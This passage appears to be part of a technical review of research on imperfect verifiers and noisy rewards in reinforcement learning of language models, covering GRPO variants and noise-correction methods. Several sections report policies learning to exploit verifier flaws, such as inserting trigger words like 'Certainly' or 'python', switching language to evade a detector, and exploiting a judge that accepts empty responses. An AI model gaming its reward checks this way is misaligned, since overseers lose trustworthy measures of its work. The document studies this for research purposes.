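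| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change. All the runs with positive J were still improving when training stopped, so Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot confirm that noisy runs eventually perform the same as clean ones.

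False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, and the equation explains why. At a success rate of 12.8%, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces widely varying rewards, so σ̃ is 0.44. One that rejects 70% of right answers gives almost everything a 0, so σ̃ is only 0.19. The equation puts the initial speed of learning at 23% of the clean speed in the first case and 52% in the second. (The paper links the difference to the 1/t and 1/t² results, but those favour the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse.)

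The collapse at J = −0.1 fits the equation less well. The equation predicts that the success rate should have fallen about 15 times more slowly than it rose with a perfect verifier, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model's responses grew too long and were cut off. The training code scores such responses 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

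### When a KL penalty lowers the end point

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under the same flip model with J positive, noise makes the policy converge to a strictly lower success rate. This seems to be the opposite result because they include a KL penalty of fixed strength β.

As before, the best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted reference model, with weights that are here exp(A/β), where A is a response's expected advantage. Each round of training therefore sets the odds of a right answer to

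odds = reference odds × exp(J / (βσ̃))

Noise reduces J/σ̃, so the policy settles closer to the reference model, though still with a higher success rate. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ̃, noise with J = 0.5 leads to the same end point as doubling the KL penalty on clean rewards.

How much this matters depends on β. Suppose the reference model solves a prompt 30% of the time, and the verifier marks 25% of correct answers wrong and 25% of wrong answers correct, so that J = 0.5. Applying the formula repeatedly until the success rate stops changing gives these end points.

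| KL penalty β | Perfect verifier | 25% of marks flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 100% | 54% |
| 0.5 | close to 100% | 77% |
| 0.2 | close to 100% | 99% |
| 0.1 | close to 100% | over 99.9% |

The theorem holds in every row, but with a weak penalty the loss is negligible. Rad and colleagues derive the same behaviour when they add a KL penalty to their equation. The end point then depends on J and, when J is positive, approaches 100% as the penalty approaches zero. The two theories therefore agree under the same assumption about the penalty.

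In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, independent flips lowered accuracy considerably. The table shows accuracy after Dr. GRPO training without noise correction.

| Model and task | No noise | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, grade-school maths | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school maths | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, competition maths | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
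| Llama-3.2-3B, competition maths | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Gupta and Joshi point out that these losses could reflect slower learning rather than a worse end point, because the runs made a fixed number of passes through the data. The runs also left out clipping. In a short test, restoring it raised the uncorrected accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so some of the losses may come from the training set-up.

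### Reversing whole groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most reassuring results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward for each response was the fraction of its three tests that it passed. In the main experiment, they occasionally reversed every test result for all 16 responses to a prompt, and they redrew this noise each time the prompt came up.

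Without noise, validation reward late in training averaged 89.0%. The average stayed within one point of that at reversal rates from 5% to 20%, and was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reward clearly fell at 40%, where the best score in each run averaged 8.3 points below the clean runs.

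Reversing a whole group has a simple effect on its advantages. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the mean becomes 1 − r̄, and

(1 − r) − (1 − r̄) = −(r − r̄)

The standard deviation does not change, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If the code reverses a group with probability ε, the expected advantage is

(1 − ε) × A + ε × (−A) = (1 − 2ε) × A

At a reversal rate ε of 20%, the expected update is 60% of what it would be without noise, and at 30% it is 40%. The expected update points in the right direction as long as ε is below 50%. Unanimous groups stay unanimous, so the noise adds nothing to them.

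Independent flips shrink the expected reward differences by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, but they also change the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 or 1, large groups and a 10% flip rate, the expected advantages are 80% of the clean ones when the policy is right half the time, the same as with whole-group reversals. They fall to 62% when the policy is right 90% of the time and to 35% when it is right 98% of the time, because the flips then add variance. Independent flips also create false differences within groups whose clean rewards are all the same.

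Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of noise at a rate of 10%. The figures are average validation rewards at the same late step.

| What the code reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for a whole group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test's results for a whole group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All results for individual responses | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Individual test results | 85.2% | 86.4% |

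Noise shared across the group did less harm than independent noise in both models. However, most noisy settings had only one or two runs, and the validation set was small, at 90 problems.

Noise with the same error rates can produce different training signals. In another version of the noise, the code made one random draw per group for turning all passes into failures and a separate draw for turning all failures into passes. If exactly one of these changes happens, all rewards in the group become equal and the advantages vanish. When each change has a 30% probability, the advantages survive intact 49% of the time, vanish 42% of the time and change sign 9% of the time. If a single draw instead reverses every reward in the group 30% of the time, the advantages change sign whenever it does. The expected update is the same in both cases, but its variance is half as large with two draws.

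A real verifier is unlikely to reverse a whole group's rewards, since it would have to accept every wrong answer to a prompt and reject every right one. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored 24,998 groups of eight responses with rule-based checkers and found the within-group error correlation of 0.53 reported earlier. At that correlation, the errors in a group carry about as much information as those in 1.7 independent responses. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Even strongly correlated errors need not reverse the advantages. If a checker rejects every answer in a group, including the right ones, the advantages are only set to zero.

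Some of the apparent tolerance to noise comes from the model learning to format and finish its answers. A response without a code block received a penalty of 0.25, which the noise did not affect. At a reversal rate of 50%, the test results carried no usable information on average, but the model's best scores still averaged 60%, up from 49% before training.

### Language models as verifiers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's average reward on the real tests peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% when it was trained on the tests themselves. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% after about 40 steps and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

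Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge also accepted more wrong ones. The smaller judge did about ten times as much damage as reversing 30% of groups at random. Each judge had only one run, and the comparison does not isolate the cause. But observed reward rising while true reward falls is the usual sign of overoptimisation, which random flips cannot produce.

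### Learning that stalled at 20% flips

Shen and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual responses while training on competition mathematics with groups of eight responses. With 10% of rewards flipped, GRPO learned slowly. With 20% flipped, its accuracy did not meaningfully improve in the first 100 steps, which they describe as a complete collapse.

The theory does not predict this, because J is still 0.6. The paper's modified version of GRPO kept learning under the same noise, so the rewards still contained usable information. The short run probably explains part of the result. In a separate comparison without added noise, GRPO levelled off at only 51% to 52% within 100 steps, and the other runs in that comparison started at 46% to 49%. If the clean gain in the noise test was similarly small, a weaker signal could easily have made it too small to see.

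In other experiments with independent flips, including those of Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues, models continued to learn at comparable or higher noise levels. Shen and colleagues' result shows that 20% noise can set training back 100 steps, but it does not establish 20% as a limit.

### Wrong answer keys

In practice, a wrong reward often comes from a wrong answer in the dataset. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that this kind of noise does much more harm than earlier work suggested.

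Zhu and Kang started from a dataset in which another team had replaced the correct answers to mathematics problems with a model's wrong answers. Of the supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because a checker had rejected a correct answer written in an equivalent form. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong labels, on which they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO.

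Training entirely on wrong labels gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, depending on the benchmark. That was about the same as, or somewhat worse than, rewarding any response that put its answer in a box. Every noise level tested reduced accuracy, and the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

A wrong label acts like a wrong majority vote. J for that prompt is minus the share of wrong responses that match the label. These labels were mistakes the model already tended to make, so that share could be substantial. For the same reason, the model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels.

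Since J is negative on every such prompt, the theory predicts that the model gets worse at those prompts. Yet its first-attempt accuracy on new problems was slightly higher than the untrained model's, probably because habits such as boxing the answer carry over to new problems, while a particular wrong answer does not. When the models had several attempts at each problem, the untrained one scored up to 6.1 points higher.

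Replacing the labels with random numbers did the most damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is surprising because few responses should match a random label, so in most groups every reward should be 0 and the group should have no effect on training. Accidental matches may explain the drop, because a lone match in a group gets the largest possible advantage, however poor its reasoning. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

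They also studied human annotation errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Of 600 training examples, 372 (62%) needed correcting. Across five starting models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected data. This is the best evidence that ordinary annotation errors matter at scale, although 62% is a high error rate.

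### Whether Qwen models learn from meaningless rewards

The dataset of wrong answers came from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues. They reported that Qwen models improved by up to 24 points on MATH-500 when trained on wrong labels, coming within 5 points of training on correct ones, and that rewards assigned at random also produced large gains. If the reward hardly matters for these models, testing them provides little evidence about tolerance to noise.

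Zhu and Kang attribute the result for wrong labels mainly to the right answers among them. This explanation cannot account for gains from random rewards, which do not use labels.

*Spurious Rewards* explains the gains from random rewards as a side effect of clipping. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the clipping range ε is 0.2. Clipping stops a decrease once the probability falls below 0.72, but it never stops an increase, because the upper limit of 1.08 is above 1. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping limits changes in both directions, at 0.016 and 0.024. Clipping can therefore push the policy towards tokens that are already likely, even if the random advantages average zero.

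Random rewards help only if the tokens the model already prefers lead to right answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems, so the model already gave their answers a high probability and mainly needed to learn the expected answer format. Accuracy jumped once random-reward training had taught it that format. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised.

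Researchers still dispute the role of clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports further experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. It attributes the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Memorisation and format learning account for much of the effect on MATH-500, but they do not explain when clipping produces a gain.

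Rewarding format alone can raise accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps with a reward for correct formatting, regardless of the answer. The model used the format 97% of the time, and its accuracy rose about a third as much as it did with exact rewards. Researchers should therefore compare a noisy run with a format-only run as well as with the untrained model.

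### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random flips give the policy no pattern to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers whose errors depended on the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that made the true reward easy to track. Training ran for 500 steps with four responses per prompt. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies for the two trigger words below; a perfect verifier gave 85.6%.

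| Verifier's error | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips 20% or 50% of marks on right answers, or on wrong ones, at random | Slower learning, mostly with a similar end point |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | Slower learning, similar end point |
| Rejects all right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% |
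| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

The policy could learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. The false negative rate started near 100% and then fell quickly.

False positives had the opposite dynamics. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and 5% of its responses contain the trigger word, regardless of whether they are right. The false positive rate starts at only 5%, and J is high, at 0.95. Every response with the trigger earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average. With only the mean subtracted, responses with the trigger have an average advantage of +0.76 and the rest −0.04. The policy therefore learns to use the word, the false positive rate climbs towards 100%, and J falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues'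 equation allows J to change, but this fall cannot be predicted from a measurement of J taken before training.

Whether accuracy levels off or collapses depends on what else the model writes when it uses the trigger. With "Certainly", the model added a polite opening to otherwise normal arithmetic, while with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

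A verifier with a lower total error rate can even produce worse results. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right number on either side. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer errors at the start. The one-sided verifier led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten prevented most of the harm in the runs that had levelled off. In the run that had collapsed, this only delayed the collapse, but using the verifier on every second step prevented it.

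Egashira and colleagues designed these errors, but policies also learn to exploit flaws in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of training against a model judge on competition mathematics, with ten runs that differed only in their random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to exploit the judge's acceptance of empty responses.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

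Zhang tested naturally occurring persistent errors, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. One group of models trained on MBPP's original tests, which always accept certain wrong programs. The other group trained on the same tasks with the larger second suite. The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, with five 400-step runs for each suite.

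The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the models learned. On new tasks, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Two other model families also stayed within the margin.

Unlike random flips, these errors do not average out, but they had little effect, apparently because the policy did not exploit them. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was already at its long-run level in the first steps, and it did not grow, even in a follow-up twice as long. The untrained models had produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate cheating. A bug that gets past the tests for one task usually earns no reward on the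 next, so the policy has no general trick to learn.

Developers can use a small amount of compute to find such weak spots before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved reward the policy later received on each task. The study covers only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on short programs, and a more capable policy trained for longer might find a general exploit.

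### What explains the disagreement

Much of the disagreement about random noise arises because studies stop training at different points. Rad and colleagues' clean runs were still improving when training stopped, and the noisy runs had made 73% of the clean gain at J = 0.7 and 23% to 40% at J = 0.3, roughly in proportion to J. Plesner and colleagues' clean runs had nearly levelled off, so the noisy runs had time to catch up, and those with a 20% reversal rate (J = 0.6) kept almost all of the clean gain. Shen and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, which is the least favourable case for a noisy run.

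The structure of the noise explains most of the remaining variation in damage. Plesner and colleagues found that independent flips reduce performance by a few points more than whole-group reversals at the same rate. Wrong answer keys do more damage than either because they repeatedly reward the same mistake. But the leaky test suites show that persistence alone does not determine the damage. The severe failures occurred when one behaviour earned undeserved reward across many prompts, and in those cases the initial error rate gave almost no warning.

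In RLHF, the errors of a frozen reward model are much more like those of the four-billion-parameter judge or the "Certainly" verifier than like random flips. The experiments with random flips therefore don't show that a reward model that misranks 20% or 30% of pairs is safe to train on.

No published theory predicts which models will tolerate a given amount of noise. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% without noise. It had started at 4.8%, so much of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Llama did better than Qwen in El Mansouri and colleagues' tests at J = 0.3, where Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.

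## Correcting advantages with an estimate of the noise

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs, and in which direction, can use those rates to correct the advantages. One approach rescales the rewards so that they are right on average. Another gives less weight to groups whose advantages are probably wrong, and the two approaches can treat the same group in opposite ways.

### A reward that is right on average

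In the flip model, a response with true reward r has an average observed reward of ρ⁺ + Jr. Subtracting the false positive rate ρ⁺ and dividing by Youden's index J gives a corrected reward

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / J

whose average is the true reward:

E[r̂ | r] = (ρ⁺ + Jr − ρ⁺) / J = r

El Mansouri and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on classifiers trained with wrong labels. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7. An observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The corrected rewards then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for right answers and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for wrong ones.

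The correction increases the variance of the rewards. If the policy is right half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 of perfect rewards. The correction multiplies both the reward gap between right and wrong answers and the random scatter by 1/J, so each response carries as much information as before. With error rates of 40% and 50%, J is 0.1 and the variance is about 100 times that of perfect rewards.

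### What the correction changes in GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Under GRPO, the correction alone has no effect, because r̂ and r̃ produce identical advantages. Group normalisation cancels any constant added to all the rewards and any positive factor that multiplies them.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the divisor. They estimate the variance that the true rewards would have had, by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the flips add:

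Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − r̄)ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)] / J²

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's corrected rewards, which estimates the policy's success rate. The code divides by √Z, with a small floor in case Z is close to zero or negative. In large groups, this restores the advantages to their proper average size.

Their experiments used groups of five, which give only a rough estimate. With a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 10%, and one observed success in the group, the estimated success rate r̄ is exactly zero, so the success is probably false. But Z is only 0.08, and dividing by its square root gives that success an advantage of +4.0, compared with +1.79 under ordinary GRPO. With the error rates of one reward model they tested, Z is negative for a group with four successes out of five, so the floor alone determines the size of the advantages.

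Dr. GRPO removes ρ⁺ when it subtracts the mean, so the correction only has to divide by J. The researchers used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so this division increased every advantage by the same factor. The average update then matches the one that perfect rewards would give. In theory, this keeps noise from making training with a KL penalty end at a worse policy.

But a developer could get nearly the same effect by lowering the KL coefficient, without knowing the error rates. Multiplying the reward's gradient by 1/J is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty by J and then scaling the whole loss by 1/J. AdamW, the optimiser used in these experiments, largely cancels that scaling. At J = 0.7, the correction should therefore behave much like uncorrected training with the KL coefficient lowered from 0.01 to 0.007.

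### Estimating the error rates

To measure a reward model's error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems with their reference answers. They corrupted half of the answers by changing numbers in the maths solutions or adding bugs to the programs, then scored all the answers with the reward model. They counted a positive score as 1 and a negative score as 0. They estimated ρ⁺ as the share of corrupted answers that received a 1, and ρ⁻ as the share of correct answers that received a 0.

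For grade-school maths, this left 747 answers of each kind. The paper's theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value. This bound is conservative, and the ordinary standard error gives a smaller margin of about ±0.045 for the noisier of the two maths reward models, or 10% of its J of 0.46. The code reward model had a J of only 0.24, estimated from about 445 answers of each kind, so its margin is about a quarter of J.

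A larger problem is that the calibration answers may not resemble what the policy writes. A reference solution with one number changed may be easier to reject than a fluent mistake by the policy, which would make the estimate of ρ⁺ too low. The cut-off at zero also works only if zero separates right answers from wrong ones, and a reward model trained only on comparisons has no such fixed point. For helpfulness, there may be no agreed set of right answers to calibrate on.

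### Results of the unbiased correction

With artificial flips at known rates, the correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons under Dr. GRPO. The table shows ten of them, with arrows from uncorrected to corrected training.

| Model and task | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, grade-school maths | 69.4% → 71.2% | 62.2% → 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school maths | 59.8% → 71.0% | 50.2% → 54.7% | 65.7% |
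| Qwen3-1.7B, competition maths | 39.7% → 43.3% | 34.2% → 39.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition maths | 51.0% → 51.7% | 52.6% → 53.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 39.5% → 45.2% | 24.9% → 31.6% | 52.2% |

Sixteen gains out of sixteen are unlikely to be chance, but their cause is unclear. According to the theory in the previous section, noise should hardly lower the end point when the KL coefficient is as small as 0.01. The theory also cannot explain why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the noise-free run by five points, since the correction at best reproduces clean training with extra variance. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser, but they did not include an uncorrected run with a weaker KL penalty, which would be a useful control. They did check that clipping does not account for the gains. In 50-step runs with PPO's usual clipping,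 the correction still added 4.0 to 7.7 points.

The tests with real reward models are closer to RLHF, although their tasks still had checkable answers. All runs in this table used Dr. GRPO.

| Policy and task | Reward model | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 72.6% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | 70.9% → 73.2% |
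| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 9.0% → 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

The largest gains are 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code. All runs used the same random seed, so the paper does not directly measure how much results vary between runs.

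The GRPO experiments accidentally measure how much runs of the same algorithm can differ. They include a version that corrects the rewards but keeps the ordinary standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this version is algebraically the same as uncorrected GRPO, but its accuracy differed from that of uncorrected GRPO by −3.7, −0.3 and +0.8 points in three tests. The drop of 3.7 points is better read as variation between runs than as confirmation that the correction needs both parts, which is how they read it. The full correction gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected GRPO in those tests, which is within this variation.

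The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the correction. With the Llama-based reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% under uncorrected GRPO and 74.9% under corrected Dr. GRPO.

### Shrinking unreliable advantages

Shen and colleagues take the second approach. Their method, S-GRPO ("stable GRPO"), multiplies all the advantages in a group by a weight w between 0 and 1, which is small when the group's rewards are probably misleading. This is roughly uncertainty-aware reweighting applied to whole groups instead of single scores.

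The method assumes that each mark flips with the same probability ε in either direction. Let s be the observed share of successes in the group and t the estimated true share, (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), limited to values between 0 and 1. Write a for the observed normalised advantage and a* for the one that true rewards would give. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the expected squared error of the weighted advantage is

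E[(wa − a*)²] = w² − 2w Cov(a, a*) + 1

This is lowest at w = Cov(a, a*). Because both variables are standardised, that covariance is the correlation between the observed and true rewards. Under the flip model, the unstandardised rewards have a covariance of (1 − 2ε)t(1 − t), so

w = (1 − 2ε) × √( t(1 − t) / (s(1 − s)) )

The formula gives these weights for groups of eight.

| Observed successes | ε = 10% | ε = 15% | ε = 20% |
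|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The weight is zero when the observed share of successes is no higher than the error rate, because errors alone could then account for every success. With ε at 20%, S-GRPO therefore gives no weight to groups of 16 with three or fewer successes (18.75% or less). By symmetry, it also gives no weight to groups with 13 or more.

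In the group of five with one observed success, S-GRPO at ε = 20% and the corrected GRPO both estimate a true success rate of zero. S-GRPO then discards the group, whereas the corrected GRPO more than doubles the group's advantages. Dividing by an estimate of the clean standard deviation gives unbalanced groups more weight, even when their imbalance is a reason to distrust them.

### Benchmark results for S-GRPO

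Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 competition problems and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 37.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.7% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The gains over Dr. GRPO are 2.4, 2.2 and 2.5 points. Only the comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model is like for like, because the other two Dr. GRPO scores come from earlier papers. The gains over GRPO, which Shen and colleagues ran themselves on all three models, are 3.4, 1.5 and 4.5 points. Each of their own scores is the average of a run's three best checkpoints. They did not repeat the training runs, so their error ranges describe only the spread among those checkpoints.

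These runs had no added noise. S-GRPO was meant to counter the reward errors that occur when faulty reasoning reaches a right answer, but the benchmarks also grade only the final answer, so they cannot show whether the reasoning improved. The gains may come from putting less weight on very easy and very hard prompts, which Dr. GRPO also does to a lesser degree. The randomness of the policy's output fell smoothly with S-GRPO but swung widely without it, which suggests that S-GRPO made the updates steadier.

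The more direct evidence about noise is the 100-step test described earlier, in which S-GRPO kept learning with 20% of rewards flipped.

### The successes that S-GRPO discards

S-GRPO's discarding of groups does the most harm on hard prompts, where the policy has the most to learn. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and the verifier makes no mistakes. In groups of eight, 83% of those with at least one success have exactly one. S-GRPO discards all of these when ε is 15%, the value Shen and colleagues chose for their two smaller models. With groups of 16 and ε at 20%, it discards 99% of the groups that contain a success.

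The filter also lets much of the noise through. If 20% of marks actually flip, a prompt that the policy never solves still gets four or more successes out of 16 in 40% of groups. All of these successes are false, but each of those groups passes the filter with a weight of at least 0.38.

Much of the loss comes from assuming that both kinds of error are equally common. The same derivation with separate rates gives

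w = J × √( t(1 − t) / (s(1 − s)) ), where t = (s − ρ⁺)/J

If a rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 10.4% of right ones, a lone success among eight answers would then get a weight of 0.94, and a lone failure would get 0.41. If both error rates were 10%, each would get a weight of 0.42. Shen and colleagues leave unequal error rates to future work.

With some verifiers, a lone success is suspect. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies verifiers whose rejections are usually right but whose acceptances are often wrong, so a single symmetric error rate cannot describe them. Public tests rejected 82% to 91% of wrong programs, constraint checks rejected 35% to 56% of wrong answers to logic puzzles, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones.

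Accepting an answer only if a second judge agrees can make rare successes more trustworthy without discarding them. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, by Budianu and Bejar, studies an algorithm that gives rare successes even more weight than GRPO does, so a lone false success is especially harmful. If the first judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, the second accepts 20%, and they err independently, both accept only 2%. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, adding the second judge would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 34% to 72%, if neither judge rejects right answers. The second judge would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

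### Corrections that use only the false negative rate

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction turns the observed reward into an unbiased estimate of the true reward, as El Mansouri and colleagues do, and requires both error rates. The forward correction, which requires only the false negative rate, reweights the terms of the gradient so that the average update points in the right direction.

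It may seem odd that one rate is enough. The simplest weights of this kind multiply ∇ log π(y | x) by ρ⁻ if the verifier accepts the response and by −(1 − ρ⁻) if it rejects it. The average weights are

right response: (1 − ρ⁻)ρ⁻ − ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) = 0

wrong response: ρ⁺ρ⁻ − (1 − ρ⁺)(1 − ρ⁻) = −J

On average, the update leaves right responses alone and makes wrong ones less likely. If J is positive, the false positive rate affects only the size of the update. These weights equal the observed reward minus a constant baseline of 1 − ρ⁻, so without group normalisation they would change only the variance of the update, not its average.

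According to Gupta and Joshi, both of Cai and colleagues' corrections are applied after group normalisation, which would cancel them if they were applied before it. When a checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues report that the forward version learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise, as expected of a method that does not divide by J.

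They also estimate the false negative rate during training. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3, so a small language model rechecks about 10% of the rejections. This keeps the estimate current as the policy changes, but the estimate depends on the small model's accuracy. Suppose the policy is right half the time and the model judge from the MATH-500 comparison does the rechecking. That judge accepts a third of wrong answers, so it will overturn many correct rejections. If its errors are independent of the checker's, the estimated false negative rate would be about 32%, three times the true rate.

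### When the rates are wrong or differ between prompts

Under Dr. GRPO, a moderate error in the estimated rates does little harm. If the true J is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.8, every advantage is 63% of its intended size but keeps the right sign on average. Errors are most harmful when J is close to zero, because a small error then changes 1/J greatly and can give the estimate the wrong sign, which makes training reinforce wrong answers. S-GRPO needs no labelled data, but Shen and colleagues tuned its ε by comparing final results. The best value was 15% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

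Differences between prompts are a more serious problem, because a single pair of error rates cannot correct them. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If its false positive rate were the same on both, J would be about 0.48 lower for the hard prompts. Dividing by a shared J scales both groups equally, so the hard prompts remain underweighted.

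When answer keys are wrong, some prompts have a negative J. Their advantages have the wrong sign and should be reversed, but a correction shared across prompts makes them larger instead. Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction on training data in which half the answers were wrong, and supplied the true noise rate. The correction did not consistently beat plain GRPO, and it scored at least 3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. On database queries with real annotation errors, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on data with the errors fixed. For one 120-billion-parameter model, the correction was significantly worse than plain GRPO.

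Separate rates for each prompt would remove this bias but bring back the variance problem. A J of 0.2 would multiply a prompt's advantages by five and the variance of its noise by 25. A weight like S-GRPO's, which minimises the expected error, would shrink those advantages instead.

Separate rates for each type of answer are a more practical compromise. In the study of within-group errors, Xin compared five verifiers with 5,556 human labels, and no verifier was the most accurate on every type. Choosing the best verifier for each type gave 97.1% accuracy on the 55.6% of responses it covered. This figure is probably somewhat high because Xin chose and tested the verifiers on the same labels.

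### Correlated errors

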